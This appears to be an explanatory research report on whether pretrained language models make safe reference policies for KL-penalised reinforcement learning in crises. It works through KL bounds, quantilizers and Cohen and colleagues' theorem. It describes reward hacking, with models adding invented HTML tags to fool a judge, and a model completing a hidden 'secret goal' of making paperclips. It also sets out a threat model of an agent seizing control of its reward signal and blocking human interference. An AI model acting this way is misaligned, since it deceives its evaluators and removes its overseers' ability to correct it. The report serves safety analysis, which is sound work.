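# Is a pretrained language model a safe reference policy for high-stakes situations?

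## What a reference policy is, and why its behaviour in a crisis matters

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers build modern language models in two stages. In pretraining, they run the network over an enormous collection of books, news articles, code and web pages, and adjust it until it predicts the next token well. This produces a base model, which can continue a recipe or a court judgment but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training covers everything after that. Developers train the base model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and each update makes the better-rated responses more likely. This second stage produces the assistants and agents that people use.

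In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is a policy if we count its text as action. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy this way, as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over complete responses. Treating text as action is accurate for an agent whose text goes straight to a computer as commands, though it may seem fussy for a chatbot.

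### The penalty for moving away

The scoring system is often a model trained to predict which responses people would prefer, and its predictions contain errors. A policy trained on the score alone may learn to exploit those errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for adding a second term to the training. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes what happens when optimisation goes wrong: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in an absurd answer. So developers keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference policy, and penalise the model being trained for moving away from it.

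They measure the move with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions P and Q over the same actions, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

summed over the actions x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a reference policy responds to a border incident by negotiating with probability 0.9 and shooting with probability 0.1, and training produces a policy that does each half the time. The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, although people in the field call it one. If the reference instead shoots only one time in a thousand, the divergence of the same fifty-fifty policy rises to 2.76 nats. The divergence is large when a policy puts weight where the reference has almost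 none, and how large depends on exactly how small the reference's probabilities are.

The KL penalty is this quantity multiplied by a coefficient, usually written β, and subtracted from the reward. In practice, the training program estimates it token by token from the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to the text the trained model has just written. The trained policy is a compromise between the reward and the reference, so the reference's mistakes affect it too.

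The reference policy differs between training setups. Lambert reports that it is most often the instruction-tuned model, meaning a base model further trained on worked examples of following instructions. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes it as often, but not necessarily, the base model, and cites four groups that got better results with no KL penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference with the latest version of the policy, because a model can move far from its starting point over thousands of training steps. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) therefore oversimplified when they wrote, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that all cutting-edge language models were tied by a KL penalty to a purely predictive base policy.

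Huang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for doing this. They construct a case in which a base model finds a best response within about six tries on average. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm then drives the probability of that response close to zero, even as the average reward keeps rising. A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent this. Regularly resetting the reference does, but the reference then limits only how far the policy moves between resets, and those moves can add up to a large change from the base model.

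So the raw base model is the reference policy in only some training runs, and in many others the reference is a model derived from it by further training. An instruction-tuned reference has learned from worked examples how to answer, explain and refuse, but presumably very few of those examples take place during a coup. In situations the examples don't cover, the obvious remaining source of the model's behaviour is what it learned in pretraining.

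### The anchor and the stand-in

In arguments about safety, people use a base model in two ways, as an anchor and as a stand-in for humans. An imitator is a model trained to predict what a demonstrator would do, and so to reproduce it. A base model is roughly an imitator of everyone who writes. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, propose using a predictive model for difficult work, such as AI safety research, by having it predict what human researchers would write.

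Both uses assume that people mostly do not do catastrophic things. If so, a model that imitates people will mostly not do them either, and a model kept close to that one should inherit some of the restraint. But this assumption is about how people behave, while a base model learns from text.

### What people do, what texts say, what the model writes

An officer with the authority to fire receives an ambiguous radar warning. How often does such an officer fire? There could be three different numerical answers.

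- The share of real officers in that position who fired. Data of this kind, gathered independently of stories and news selection, is the human record.
- The share of written accounts in which the officer fires. It can differ from the real share because of reporting bias, the gap between how often something is written about and how often it happens.
- The share of a model's continuations of one particular prompt in which the officer fires.

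Pretraining teaches a model to predict written accounts of events rather than the events themselves. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that watches a diamond through a security camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens, the footage looks the same as if nobody had come, so predicting the footage doesn't require telling the two cases apart. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole procedure that turns the world into training text: what people write down, what reaches the internet, what developers scrape and what their filters let through. A model may well need an accurate picture of the world to predict that text well, but its output is still a prediction of the text.

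Developers know little about what pretraining data contains. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) note that current models rely overwhelmingly on crawled web pages, and that recent public collections run to trillions of tokens with no summary of their contents. They sorted one such collection into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats, where format means a page's style, intent and venue. Topic and format were close to independent, so on average, knowing a page's topic does little to help predict its format.

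*Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) reports that novels have been used as training data since the first GPT model of 2018, which learned from about seven thousand of them. It also cites a count by the journalist Alex Reisner in which about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Roland and So compared two versions of BERT, an early Google model, one trained on Wikipedia alone and one on Wikipedia plus novels, and found that the novels had a marked effect on how the model made up characters. BERT is tiny by today's standards, so we shouldn't infer a modern model's habits from it. Still, the result is relevant here because someone who asks a model what the officer does next is asking how a character behaves.

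The fourth case, which may be the important one for deployed systems, is what texts say AIs do. If a prompt tells the model it is an AI in charge of a power grid, the model has to predict what an AI would do, rather than an officer or any other human. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people, and real and fictional AIs, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. Since that character is an AI, fictional AIs such as the Terminator and HAL 9000 are among the examples it is modelled on.

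In their most striking example, someone asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and supplied the opening of a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model filled in making paperclips, the stock goal of machines in stories about AI takeover. The opening presupposed a secret goal but did not specify one, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that answer. It looks like a pretraining prior, meaning behaviour the model predicts for a character in a situation because of the text it was pretrained on. For AI characters, there is also no long human record against which to correct this prior. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a predictive model to predict an AI at all, because the predicted AI may not be safe.

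### Guessing the genre

A base model usually gets no label marking its input as a memoir or a thriller, so it has to infer the genre from the text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this kind of inference with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both sets even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network on them without author labels. Partway through an article, a linear readout of the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. Setting that state to the average for one type made the network write statements of that type 89% of the time. Real models do this less cleanly, as Andreas says, but they have the same task.

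*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) puts the idea in mathematical form. Each document begins with a draw of some hidden concept, and the text then follows from the concept. A model that predicts well has to weigh the possible concepts in the light of the prompt. With genre as the hidden concept, this gives

P(action | prompt) = Σ over genres of P(genre | prompt) × P(action | genre, prompt).

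To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a prompt reads as fiction with probability 0.6 and as a factual record with probability 0.4, and violence follows in 20% of the fiction and 1% of the records. The model assigns violence a probability of 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.124, or 12.4%. That is more than twelve times the rate in the factual records, even though the model has predicted its training text perfectly.

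Making the prompt look more factual lowers the probability of violence less than one might hope. When the probability of fiction is cut to 10%, the probability of violence is still 2.9%. The probability of fiction has to fall to about 5% to bring the probability of violence under 2%.

The error also grows when a scenario runs over several steps. Nearly all the violence in the example comes from the fiction term, so once the model has written one violent act, the probability that the text so far is fiction is 0.97. If the rates within each genre stay the same, the chance of violence at the next step rises from 12.4% to 19.4%.

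Hubinger and colleagues discuss the problem of "specifying reality rather than fiction" and class it as a minor challenge. Their remedy is to give the model more evidence, such as corroborating news reports, or dates and web addresses attached to every training document so that a prompt can include signs of a reliable source. That seems right for ordinary material, but a crisis without precedent is harder because there is no earlier factual text about it. In an informal test, they found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they carried a date after 2022, even when it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. They tentatively concluded that it treated text about the future as fiction, though the results were erratic and the model is long obsolete. A model could make the same mistake about a real emergency that resembles nothing in the record except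 thrillers.

Even if the genre were settled, the 1% in the example would be the rate of violence in factual texts, which can differ from the rate in real life because of reporting bias.

### High stakes

In this report, a high-stakes situation is a crisis, a conflict, or a chance to seize or keep power, in which a few decisions can do irreversible damage. Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment* describes the opposite case, in which no small group of decisions matters much by itself and only average behaviour over a long period counts. A system that meets a new kind of input may behave badly for a while, but its developers collect the new data and retrain it, and the total loss stays small. Christiano's formal bound on that loss scales with the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up. If a single decision can start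 a war, the bound is too large to rule out a catastrophe.

Another problem is that pretraining minimises average error across all the training text. Suppose one document in 100,000 describes a real crisis of command. If a model predicts those documents 10% worse than it should, its average error rises by about one part in a million, which no developer would notice. Real cases are rare because hardly anyone ever commands a missile battery or has the opportunity to cancel an election, but invented cases are plentiful. The model therefore learns mostly from dramatised accounts of the situations in which a wrong probability would do the most harm.

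To be safe in a crisis, a reference policy has to put very low probability on catastrophic acts. Cohen and colleagues point out that the KL penalty is appealing because it keeps outcomes that are very unlikely under the reference policy very unlikely after training. The more often a system acts, the lower the probability of catastrophe per decision has to be. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a million independent decisions have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

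The reference also has to be accurate where it is uncertain. Cohen and colleagues argue that in an unfamiliar setting, a well-behaved imitator must give non-negligible probability to actions that the person it imitates would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out. This is sound practice in forecasting, but in a reference policy it permits those actions, and reinforcement learning can exploit that.

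Perfect accuracy about people would not be enough either, because people sometimes start wars and seize power. Cohen and colleagues require only that the demonstrators can be trusted to avoid the outcomes one is worried about. Randomly chosen people might meet that condition when the worry is human extinction, but it is much less clear that they would when the worry is a coup and the prompt has put one of them in command of the army.

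## What a penalty for leaving the reference does when the reference is wrong

When a reference policy makes a catastrophic act too likely, the trained policy inherits part of the error. We can calculate how much for an idealised training run.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here x is a complete response, r(x) is its reward, E is the average over responses drawn from π, and π₀ is the reference policy. To find the maximum, take the reference, multiply the probability of each response by exp(r(x)/β), and divide by whatever constant Z makes the results add up to one. Call the result π*:

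π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z. If we put this in place of the reward in the objective, the terms containing π₀ cancel, which leaves

β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through, so the result covers long tasks as well as single answers.

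Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood, and the trained policy is the posterior. A large β corresponds to weak evidence, so the trained policy stays close to the reference. As β shrinks, the reward has more influence relative to the prior.

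With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. In their view, the method would not work without the KL penalty. They also consider a chatbot that must never swear. Its target distribution gives every response containing a swear word zero probability and keeps all the others in their original proportions. The same treatment would remove a catastrophic act, whatever its probability under the reference, but only if the developers had a test that recognised catastrophic acts without fail.

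Real training only approximates π*, because it stops early and a network can't represent every distribution. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their view gives little help in choosing settings such as β. Still, training moves towards π*, so it is the right policy to examine for the effect of a bad reference.

### How much the reward has to correct

For two actions a and b, the formula gives

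π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

So training multiplies the reference's odds by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward. Suppose that in some crisis one act is catastrophic, and all the alternatives earn the same reward as each other. A dramatised reference gives the catastrophic act a probability of 7%, a figure from an experiment with a base model in a simulated war. A less dramatised reference gives it 0.01%, a number invented for contrast. The developers want the trained policy to give it a probability of one in a million.

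Under the dramatised reference, the odds of the catastrophic act start at 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075, and have to fall by a factor of about 75,000 to meet the developers' target. The natural logarithm of 75,000 is 11.2, so the reward for the alternatives must exceed the reward for the catastrophic act by 11.2β. Under the sober reference, the odds have to fall only by a factor of 100, which requires a gap of 4.6β. If the developers achieve a gap of 4.6β but the reference is the dramatised one, the probability of the act is about 0.075%, or 750 times their target.

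The reward can also be wrong. Suppose it favours the catastrophic act by 5β, perhaps because the scoring model rates a decisive strike as competent leadership. With the sober reference, the resulting policy commits the act 1.5% of the time, compared with 92% with the dramatised reference.

If the reward is the same for the act and its alternatives, the dramatised 7% stays at 7%, however long the training lasts. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) proves a general version of this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a mechanical check sets the reward, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. The covariance between safety and reward limits how far a model's safety score can change. If the two are statistically independent, the score doesn't change. The paper presents this as an advantage, because training for mathematics doesn't have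 to damage a model's safeguards. But the theorem applies equally to a model that starts out behaving badly.

The size of a gap of 11.2β depends on β, and published values are small. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, sets β to 0.0001, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 on a set of school mathematics problems. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives a fixed value of 0.05 for open-instruct, a public training codebase. At 0.05, correcting the dramatised reference takes a reward gap of 0.56, compared with 0.23 for the sober one. At 0.0001, correcting the dramatised reference takes a gap of about 0.001. These comparisons are rough because training programs often rescale the reward before using it, but at the lower settings almost any consistent difference in reward would outweigh the penalty for leaving the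 reference.

A dramatised reference is easy to correct in situations that the reward covers. But a reward that only checks mathematical answers gives firing a missile and holding fire the same score. If the training prompts contain no crises, the training program never computes the reward or the penalty for one. The model's behaviour in a crisis then depends on how the network generalises from everything else it was trained on, which the formula for π* does not describe.

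### What a KL budget allows

A developer could cap the policy's total KL divergence from the reference at B nats per episode (one complete run of a task) instead of penalizing divergence. This cap limits the probability of any event, whatever the reward.

Sort all the ways an episode can go into two groups, those that contain the catastrophe and those that don't. Sorting can only lower the KL divergence between two policies, because it ignores differences within each group. So if the reference gives the catastrophe probability p and the trained policy gives it probability q,

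q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ B.

The two sides can be equal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) constructs policies that change how often an event happens and leave everything else in proportion. For these policies, the left-hand side is the entire divergence. Solving for the largest q gives the following ceilings.

| KL budget for the episode | Reference gives the act 7% | Reference gives the act 0.01% |
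|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 7% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 nats | about 21% | about 2.3% |
| 2 nats | about 88% | about 28% |

The dramatised reference is bad at every budget, including zero, where the trained policy copies it. The sober reference is safe only if the budget is very small. With it, a budget of 2 nats still allows a catastrophe in more than a quarter of episodes, and keeping that rate below one in a thousand would take a budget of about 0.0014 nats.

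A divergence of 2 nats is tiny for an agent that works for a long time. The divergence over an episode is the sum of the divergences at each step, so an agent that writes 10,000 tokens and differs from its reference by an average of 0.0002 nats per token diverges by 2 nats in total. A developer watching the per-token average would see almost no divergence.

These figures are upper bounds, which a policy reaches only if it uses its whole divergence budget to make the catastrophe more likely. Ordinary training presumably uses most of the budget to change format and tone and to get answers right. So a budget of 2 nats doesn't make a catastrophe likely, but a safety case that relied on the budget alone couldn't rule one out.

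Hardly anyone seems to set a budget for total divergence now. According to *Lecture 10*, OpenAI's original 2019 code raised β when the divergence exceeded a target and lowered it when the divergence fell short, which is close to a budget. TRL, a widely used training library, included a similar controller, but a later rewrite removed it. A fixed β sets the penalty per nat of divergence but doesn't limit the total.

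### Rare and extreme errors

The bound applies to the probability of an event. Someone worried about disasters also wants to limit expected harm, and a KL budget can fail to limit that at all.

Kwa and colleagues studied rewards with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They proved that if the reward under the reference has a heavy tail, then for any target and any KL divergence, however small, some policy has an average reward above the target and stays within that divergence of the reference. The construction moves a probability of c/t onto outcomes with reward above t. This raises the average reward by about c, and the KL divergence it requires goes to zero as t grows. When the extreme rewards come from scoring errors, the resulting policy gets a very high score but is no more useful than the reference. If the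 errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, this doesn't happen, and weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

They then examined two open reward models, whose score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have diverged from its reference by about 13 nats and gained almost nothing in average reward. So the failure probably didn't affect those models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. The independence assumption also seems false in practice.

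The theorem also holds with harm in place of reward, which is more worrying in crises. If the harm from the reference's actions has a heavy tail, as the death tolls of wars seem to, then no KL budget above zero limits the expected harm. This is because KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, which can stay small while a very rare outcome becomes many times more likely.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the ratio itself. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates it with the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the agent simply maximises its winnings, it may find a strategy that no trader would try.

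A quantilizer ranks the actions in the reference distribution by score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and samples from those in proportion to their reference probabilities. (This q is unrelated to the q in the bound above.) With q = 1 it imitates the reference. As q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over everything the reference might do. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference, because the probabilities of the kept actions grow by a factor of 1/q.

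With q = 0.1, the sober reference's 0.01% can rise to at most 0.1%. The dramatised reference's 7% can rise to 70%, because if violent acts score highest, they make up seven-tenths of the top tenth.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from its reference. A policy limited only by a KL budget of 2.3 nats could commit the sober reference's 0.01% act about 32% of the time, while the quantilizer could commit it at most 0.1% of the time, about 300 times less often. The quantilizer's cap also limits the effect of heavy-tailed harms, since expected harm can't exceed ten times its value under the reference.

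*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the guarantee for a score that leaves out some harms. If those harms lower true performance by k points on average when people demonstrate the task, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose a catastrophe loses 1,000 points. A reference that commits one 0.01% of the time has k = 0.1, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses at most 1 point. The theorem still holds with the 7% reference, but k is 70 and the possible loss is 700 points, so the guarantee is useless.

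No other strategy offers a better guarantee when the score can only overstate performance. If the score can also understate performance without limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Any strategy that takes an action the demonstrators never took can do arbitrarily badly.

Carey also tried quantilizers in three modified video games, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In all three, they beat a reinforcement learner that maximised the flawed score. The strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) did much better than plain imitation in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only one where the guarantee applied. One likely reason for the worse results is that the program had to learn the top slice from limited examples.

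The guarantee also covers only one choice. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of three steps could make a particular sequence 1,000 times (10 × 10 × 10) more likely, enough to raise its probability from 0.01% to 10%. Carey avoids this by treating an entire strategy for the game as a single action.

The easy way to approximate a quantilizer with a language model is to sample several responses and keep the one that scores highest. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers doing this with a generative model of a good human. A single sample is no more capable than a random good person, so it is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Taking more samples increases capability but reduces safety. With ten samples, the chance that at least one contains the catastrophic act is 0.1% under the sober reference and 52% under the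 dramatised one, and the scorer might pick that sample.

The post suggests prompting for a good and extremely capable person who wants to accomplish the task, to get more capability. With a base model, that prompt is also evidence about the genre of the text. Many thrillers feature extremely capable people with a mission, so the prompt could shift the reference in the wrong direction before any quantilizing begins.

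### What developers do now

The calculations above assume a fixed reference and a penalty that stays switched on. Recent recipes often drop at least one of these.

Most of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The original version included a KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes removing the penalty as common practice. It reports doing so to allow less restricted updates, and found no over-optimisation or instability as a result. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, reports removing the penalty because the trained model and the reference wouldn't both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

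DeepSeek kept the penalty when training its V3.2 model but varied its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. It also reports a flaw in the usual estimator of the KL divergence. When a token had become much less likely under the trained policy than under the reference, the estimator could push its probability back up with a disproportionately large and noisy update. Training a model out of something its reference tends to do would be expected to produce such tokens, so the flaw may have made bad references harder to correct. DeepSeek changed the estimator to remove the bias.

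In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on when the penalty matters. They trained small Qwen models on school mathematics. When a rule checked the answers, the penalty did not improve accuracy. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 72.9% without it and 72.4% with it. When another language model judged the answers instead, the same model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. They observed models adding many brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge.

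No rule can check whether an officer handled an ambiguous warning well, so rewards for conduct in a crisis would have to come from people or from a judge model. The penalty seems worth its drawbacks in that case, but there are other remedies. Ackermann and colleagues got 67.8% in the same experiment with no KL penalty, by discouraging the model from settling where small changes in its parameters would change the reward sharply.

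They also worked out what happens when developers reset the reference to the latest policy, as *DeepSeek-R1* does. Each round of training multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after i rounds the best policy is the same as if the original reference had stayed in place with a penalty of β/i. After ten rounds, the gap needed to bring the dramatised 7% down to one in a million falls from 11.2β to about 1.1β. The gap at which a mistaken reward would make the catastrophe likely shrinks by the same factor, so resets weaken a good reference as much as a bad one. (In their experiments, resets improved performance more than any weaker fixed penalty did, so the equivalence holds for the ideal end point and doesn't describe how training gets there.)

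Some developers keep a KL term to stabilize training. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without one got steadily worse when the reward was sparse and came only at the end of a task. The term in those experiments measured divergence from a recent snapshot of the model being trained, which had started from scratch, so it kept the updates stable without tying the policy to a pretrained model.

DeepSeek's V4 models are even further from using a penalty towards a base model. DeepSeek describes training separate specialists for different domains, first on worked examples and then with GRPO, before merging them into one model. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes, explains that the merged model writes its own responses and minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten specialists. Each specialist therefore serves as a reference in that final stage, and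 each has already been through heavy reinforcement learning. If a dramatised prior about crises reaches the merged model, it must have persisted in the specialists or in the weights from which the merged model starts.

All these recipes come from developers who publish their methods. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose much less about theirs, so it is hard to know how much the most capable models depend on a KL penalty.

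### Staying close without a penalty

A model trained without the penalty doesn't necessarily move far from where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) compared reinforcement learning with training on worked examples. Many policies can solve a new task, and they found that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own current responses, tends towards those with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Training on examples can end up arbitrarily far away. How much of its earlier skills a model forgot depended closely on this divergence (Lambert gives R² = 0.96).

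Reinforcement learning reweights responses that the model already produces, whereas training on worked examples pulls the model towards text from another source, even if the model gave that text a low probability. Lambert describes a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues in which the test replaced compass directions with left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while training on examples cut it to 1.3%.

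A model that stays close to its starting point can still change, though. *Function-Space Temporal Self-Distillation for Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that an Olmo 3 model's average score on five older benchmarks fell from 61.3 to about 57 after GRPO on science subjects, and to 54.8 after GRPO on tool use. A fully on-policy version of GRPO lowered the average less, to about 59 after science and 57.6 after tool use. None of these benchmarks measures conduct in a crisis. Developers also usually train on worked examples before reinforcement learning, so a model may already be far from the base model by the time this tendency to stay close applies.

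Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold. For the same divergence, the penalty yields more measured reward but no more true reward.

### Whether closeness makes a model safer

*how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a question posted on LessWrong, makes the case for the penalty using an old thought experiment. A man asks a device that brings about outcomes to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing the building up. The post observes that game-playing programs of the 2010s often found solutions like this and that language models rarely do. It suggests this may be partly because modern algorithms limit how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. A model trained to prefer carrying her through the front door over leaving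 her inside will generally not try explosives, unless something similar has worked before. The post adds that the limit makes such behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out.

This is plausible, but most of the limits the post describes are relative to the policy just before the update, so they control the speed of change. A policy can still move far from where it started over thousands of small steps if the reward keeps pushing it in the same direction.

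A commenter on the post raises a stronger objection. The commenter thinks KL divergence works mostly at the level of sentences. It stops a model from writing gibberish but does little to constrain its long-term plans, so the model can still write long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It separates a model's decisions about what to do next from the text that carries them out. Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, changing the text adds a penalty proportional to the text's length, while changing the decision adds roughly the same penalty however much text follows.

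The event bound supports this. Rewording a 1,000-token message, at an average of 0.05 nats per token, adds 50 nats of divergence from the reference, while raising the probability of a strike from 0.01% to 28% adds only 2. If β is 0.001, the penalty for the strike is 0.002, whereas a correct answer may receive a reward of 1. A penalty that small would do little to offset a reward that favoured striking.

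The better argument for a sober reference is that training starts from it, which matters even with no penalty. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model tries. *Through the Valley* samples eight responses per prompt. In groups of that size, an act with a probability of 0.01% appears in about one group in 1,250, so a mistaken reward has few chances to reinforce it. An act with a probability of 7% appears in 44% of groups, so training would have many chances to remove it if the reward is correct, or to make it a habit if the reward is mistaken.

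## Why unfamiliar situations weaken the anchor

The calculations so far took the reference's probabilities as given. But a reference that learned from people is an imitator, and the probability it gives to an act that people never commit depends on what it has learned to rule out. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Cohen and colleagues concluded that a KL penalty towards an imitator can fail in new situations even if the people it imitates are perfectly safe. Their argument doesn't depend on the training text containing novels or news, so the problem would remain if the text were an exact record of what people did.

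### Close to the imitator, far from the people

A developer wants the trained policy to stay close to the demonstrator, meaning the people whose behaviour the imitator learned. The KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the imitator, and pretraining brings the imitator close to the demonstrator. Together these don't guarantee that the trained policy is close to the demonstrator, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do, so if London is near Reading and Reading is near Oxford, London can't be very far from Oxford.

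Suppose the officers in the records never fire on an ambiguous warning, and the imitator gives firing a probability of one in a thousand. The KL divergence of the officers from the imitator is ln(1/0.999), or about 0.001 nats, which is an excellent fit. A trained policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the officers, because it sometimes fires and they never do. Cohen and colleagues use a similar two-action example to prove a version of this result, which holds however small the divergences of the officers and the trained policy from the imitator are. If the trained policy may diverge from the imitator by up to 1 nat, it could fire on about 22% of ambiguous warnings.

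The cause is the direction in which pretraining measures error. An imitator's loss is large when it gives a low probability to an action the demonstrator takes, but barely increases (by 0.001 nats here) when it gives a little probability to an action the demonstrator never takes. If such an action happens to earn a high reward, reinforcement learning can make it more likely.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues then show that a very careful imitator must have leftovers of this kind. Their imitator predicts the demonstrator's next action by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could be producing the demonstrator's actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so short programs count for more. After each action, the imitator multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that action.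 This procedure is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists use it as a model of ideal prediction.

Such an imitator might learn from ten years of logs at a command post where the attack alarm has never sounded. If the alarm then sounds, according to the theorem, some policy will earn almost the highest possible reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator, however cautious the officers in the logs were. The theorem requires the event to be new, and the divergence is smallest if the event is also easy to describe.

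In symbols, write K(X) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises X. If an event E happens for the first time after a history h, then for any target value v below the best achievable one, some policy π has a value above v and

KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h)) bits,

where ξ is the imitator, U is the utility function that the agent maximises, and ξ(h) is the probability that ξ gave to the history. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The constant d is the length of some general code for searching through plans and applying Bayes' rule, and it doesn't depend on the event or on how long the agent runs. The last term looks awkward, but v can be adjusted slightly to make the product a round number with a short description. Nothing on the right-hand side measures how safe the demonstrator was.

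The proof pairs every program with a twin. For a program in which the officers always telephone headquarters before acting, the twin behaves identically until the alarm sounds and then does whatever maximises U. The twin needs extra code to recognise the alarm, compute U and search for a plan that reaches the target value. The length of that code is at most Δ, the right-hand side of the bound, so the twin's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

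Ten years of logs don't change this ratio, because both programs predicted every entry equally well. If the alarm had sounded before, the officers would have telephoned headquarters, and the twin would have lost most of its weight for predicting something else. Because the alarm is new, the twins of all the programs together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when it sounds. From then on, every twin predicts the policy π, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it. The logarithm of π's probability divided by the imitator's is therefore at most Δ bits, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

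Most of the divergence comes at the beginning. After a few actions that only the twins predicted, the imitator gives the twins more weight and predicts more actions like these. In the earlier example, the model likewise put nearly all its weight on the text being fiction after it wrote one violent act.

An agent with a fixed KL budget could also copy the imitator, which uses none of the budget, until something new happens, and then use all of it. Cohen and colleagues are mainly worried about an agent that could get the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of its own reward signal and stopping people from interfering. Such an agent's utility is the sum of its rewards, which a very short program can compute, so K(U) is small.

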